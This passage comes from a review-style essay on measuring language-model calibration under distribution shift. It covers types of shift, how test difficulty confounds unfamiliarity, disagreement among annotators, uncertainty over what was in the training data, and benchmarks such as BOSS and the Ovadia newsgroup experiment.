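In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ doesn't, so the texts are different but each would get the same label as before. In label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ doesn't. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same text now has a different answer. The survey's example is the question "Which team does Lionel Messi play for?", whose answer changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in 2023.

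Label shift can ruin calibration without a single unusual sentence. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. The right confidence that a review with this phrase is positive is 80%. If only 10% of later reviews are positive, it is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.1}{4 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} \approx 31\%$$

A change in the mix of topics can also worsen calibration. Matta and colleagues point out that calibration depends on the test questions as well as the model. For example, a classifier that is 80% confident in its label for every film review might be right on 90% of comedy reviews and 70% of horror reviews. Its ECE would be zero on an equal mix of the two but 10 points on horror reviews alone, even if it had seen plenty of them in training.

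Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, proposed a distinction better suited to language. Background shift changes features of the text that don't decide the label, as when a sentiment classifier is moved from film reviews to restaurant reviews. Semantic shift changes features that do, as when a classifier is given requests outside its trained categories. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, a classifier's confidence was better at detecting semantic shift, and the probability a language model assigned to the text was better at detecting background shift. Ulmer and colleagues' three languages also differed in the type of shift tested, which was semantic for English and mainly background for Danish and Finnish.

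Image researchers often distinguish near shift, where the new data are meaningfully related to the old, from far shift, where they aren't. Ulmer and colleagues found this distinction somewhat arbitrary and hard to apply to language, where the new text might differ in dialect, genre or author. For example, it isn't obvious whether a tweet about a football match is nearer to a newspaper report of the match or to a tweet about cooking.

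Some shifts don't show in the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies changes in variables that a model can't infer from what it reads. Suppose a model uses doctors' notes from one hospital to predict which patients will return, and is then used at a second hospital where patients are older but the notes leave out their age. The second hospital's notes could look just like the first's and still require different predictions. According to the paper, correcting only for visible changes can make estimates of performance too optimistic.

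### Hard text and unfamiliar text

A second dataset is often harder than the first as well as different, sometimes on purpose. To build HellaSWAG, its makers had a language model write wrong endings for each passage, trained a classifier to spot them, and replaced the endings it spotted. They repeated this until even BERT had trouble. Desai and Durrett later tested BERT on HellaSWAG, whose questions had been selected partly because BERT gets them wrong.

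This kind of selection lowers accuracy without necessarily making the text less familiar. Matta and colleagues describe the extreme case, a test of only questions the model answered wrongly. Its accuracy on that test is zero, so any confidence above zero is too high, and no model could pass.

*SCOPE* (2026) shows how strongly difficulty can affect a transfer test. It sets a cut-off for accepting a language model's verdict on which of two answers is better, so that at most 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong. The limit held when the researchers set the cut-off on one benchmark and used it on another of similar difficulty. The error rate reached 20% when they set the cut-off on an easier benchmark and used it on a harder one. When they did the reverse, the error rate was between 3.5% and 6.7%, so the cut-off was stricter than necessary.

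Xie and colleagues' results can be used to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, although the paper doesn't present them that way. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on ARC-Easy and tested it on ARC-Challenge and SciQ, and they also fine-tuned it directly on each of those two sets. The test questions are the same in both experiments, and only the training differs. Each cell gives ECE after training on the same dataset as the test questions, then after training on ARC-Easy.

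| Method | ARC-Challenge | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2 → 18.3 | 6.4 → 6.7 |
| Label smoothing | 15.2 → 18.7 | 3.2 → 5.0 |
| IB-EDL | 4.0 → 11.1 | 2.3 → 3.2 |
| EUA-Cal | 3.6 → 9.3 | 2.2 → 2.5 |

A model given ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Easy had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.5 on ARC-Easy and 18.3 on ARC-Challenge. Only about one point of that twelve-point rise can be attributed to unfamiliarity, because a model trained on ARC-Challenge was nearly as badly calibrated there. The rest comes from the questions.

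The two methods with good calibration on familiar questions lost much more when the training data changed, 7 points for IB-EDL and nearly 6 for EUA-Cal, so part of their advantage depends on training data that match the test. The exact figures are weak evidence, because the shifts are mild, between sets of science questions, and the training sets differ in size. The comparison does suggest that many reported failures under textual shift occur partly because the questions are hard.

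### Disputed labels and undisclosed training data

Measuring calibration also assumes that each example has a correct label, but on many language tasks careful annotators disagree about what that label is. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the usual practice of measuring calibration against the majority label makes little sense in such cases.

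When annotators disagree, a model can match their judgements exactly and still have a high ECE. Suppose that for every sentence pair in a test, 60 of 100 annotators say the second sentence follows from the first and 40 say it doesn't. A model that gives "follows" a probability of 60% matches this split. Measured against the majority label, however, it is always right but only 60% confident, so its ECE is 40 points, while a model that gives "follows" 100% has an ECE of zero. If annotators disagree more about tweets than about photo captions, moving between the two can change ECE even when the model matches annotators' judgements equally well on both. With free-text answers, ECE also depends on the rule for marking them right or wrong.

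Researchers also have difficulty telling whether a text is new to a language model. Ovadia and colleagues trained their image networks from random weights, so they knew every picture in the training data. A pretrained language model has been trained on a vast collection of text that its developer may not disclose, and a test set from a public website may well be in it. This problem comes from pretraining rather than from language, since CLIP, a pretrained image model, may also have been trained on drawings and artwork like those used to test it.

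To test models on unfamiliar text, some researchers write private questions, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did, or use questions that appeared after the model's training. Others ask only whether the text differs from the data they used for fine-tuning or for setting a threshold. They can answer this because they control those data, but the result may not hold for text that is entirely new to the model.

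### The newsgroup experiment

The 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues also included a text experiment, using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups. The classifier was small even for its time, a one-layer LSTM with 32 units that read at most 250 words of each post. It learned to tell apart the ten even-numbered groups and classified 95.5% of new posts from them correctly. The researchers used posts from the ten odd-numbered groups as shifted text, and sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news, as completely different text.

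Since the groups are normally numbered in alphabetical order, this split separates baseball from hockey and PC hardware from Mac hardware. Giving baseball posts to a model trained on hockey posts but not baseball posts is a sensible test of whether it can detect unfamiliar text. But "baseball" is not among the model's ten labels, so every answer it gives for those posts is wrong. The paper counts an input as shifted only if its correct label is among the trained classes, so the unfamiliar posts in its text experiment are all foreign rather than shifted.

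Ovadia and colleagues therefore couldn't measure calibration on the shifted posts. Instead, they compared entropy on the different kinds of text and measured the classifier's accuracy above various confidence thresholds on a mix of familiar and foreign text. With 1,000 texts of each kind, accuracy is about 48% if the classifier answers everything. If a threshold keeps 900 familiar posts, 880 of them classified correctly, and 100 foreign ones, accuracy rises to 88%. This figure depends mostly on how well confidence separates familiar from foreign text, and partly on how well it separates correct answers from errors on familiar text.

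Ensembles clearly did best on this measure, and only they had consistently higher entropy on the shifted posts. Temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty on those posts, and two methods that put randomness only in the network's last layer did worse than the plain LSTM. These findings are about detection, while the paper's well-known conclusion that calibration worsens as shift grows rests on its other data. Three years later, Ulmer and colleagues had the same problem with their English voice commands.

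### Tests built for text

The most deliberate attempt to fix this is BOSS, a benchmark that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. It covers sentiment, toxic comments, inference, names and question answering, with one familiar dataset and three shifted ones for each task. The familiar dataset must be large and varied. The shifted ones must come from distinct sources and have low similarity in meaning to the familiar data and to each other, as measured by a model that compares texts. They must also be hard enough that a model trained on the familiar data loses considerable accuracy.

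The similarity rule is clearly better than picking whatever dataset is at hand, and the shifted texts have valid labels. The accuracy rule brings back the problem with HellaSWAG, because it favours hard datasets over ones that are merely different. Several of the chosen sets, including ANLI, contain questions that people wrote to fool models. BOSS also measures accuracy, not confidence. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, fine-tuning did best on BOSS's familiar data, while large models given examples only in the prompt did better on shifted data.

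Some newer tests keep the questions fixed and vary the data used to set up the confidence method. In one experiment, *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) always tests on TriviaQA, but sets the threshold for flagging wrong answers using TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, or school mathematics. If a threshold meant to catch 80% of wrong answers catches 60%, the error is 20 points. Stacey and colleagues do much the same for probes with their evaluation framework, ProbeDrift. It defines the steps between datasets by task name rather than by a measured distance.

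| Test | How the shift varies | Correct label on shifted inputs? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, photographs | 16 corruptions, five strengths | Yes | Calibration |
| Ovadia and colleagues, newsgroups | Other groups, then news | No | Entropy, accuracy above a threshold |
| BOSS | Three datasets per task | Yes | Accuracy |
| *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* | Three sources for the threshold | Yes | Share of wrong answers caught |
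| Stacey and colleagues | Five kinds of training data | Yes | Error ranking |
| Xie and colleagues, text | Three datasets, in no order | Yes | Calibration |

None of these text tests measures calibration as shift increases in graded steps, which has been possible with the photographs since 2019. Xie and colleagues' paper plots ECE against increasing corruption on two image datasets but has only one table for text.

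However, images are easier to study than text mostly when the damage is artificial. When a hospital replaces a scanner, its patients may change too, and researchers can't grade the new scans into five levels of severity. Roschewitz and colleagues tested image models on real changes of this sort and had to work with whatever shifts their datasets contained, as researchers on text do.

### The gap in 2026

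Uncertainty in language models now has a substantial literature. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) draws on 574 papers and classifies 120 of them, its core set, by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage at which it arises. It doesn't classify them by whether they tested their methods under distribution shift, so we can't tell from the survey how common such tests are.

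The only available count comes from *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), which takes it from another survey. Of 19 uncertainty methods that learn from labelled answers, 10 had been tested in some way under distribution shift. The paper presents this as a sign of severe neglect, though a little over half is better than the complaints of 2022 would suggest. The count covers only one family of methods and doesn't distinguish a systematic test from a single added table.

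Surveys also tend to treat confidence and shift as separate subjects. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* has a chapter on each. The shift chapter covers detecting unfamiliar inputs, staying accurate on them and adapting to them, while the uncertainty chapter mentions shift only in passing. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists seven dimensions of robustness, and calibration isn't among them. It describes robustness evaluation as fragmented, with no agreed definitions or benchmarks. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) says that current benchmarks don't adequately measure calibration or transfer under shift. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) finds no comprehensive comparison of uncertainty methods across tasks and real uses, so developers rely on trial and error.

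Neglect therefore explains the gap between text and image research better in 2019 than in 2026. The amount of work on text has caught up, but the design of the tests has not, and the difficulties of text itself are a likelier reason than neglect. Some of the remaining gap was still avoidable. Researchers can hold the test questions fixed and change the training data without building new datasets, and Xie and colleagues had already run the necessary experiments.

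Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may provide something like a graded test for text. Lin and colleagues measured calibration at checkpoints over runs of up to 50 steps, and found that averaging over whole runs could hide overconfidence that appeared only late. Steps are easy to count, and every checkpoint can be scored by whether the task succeeds. But runs still going at step 40 probably have the hardest tasks, so researchers would have to control for difficulty here as well.
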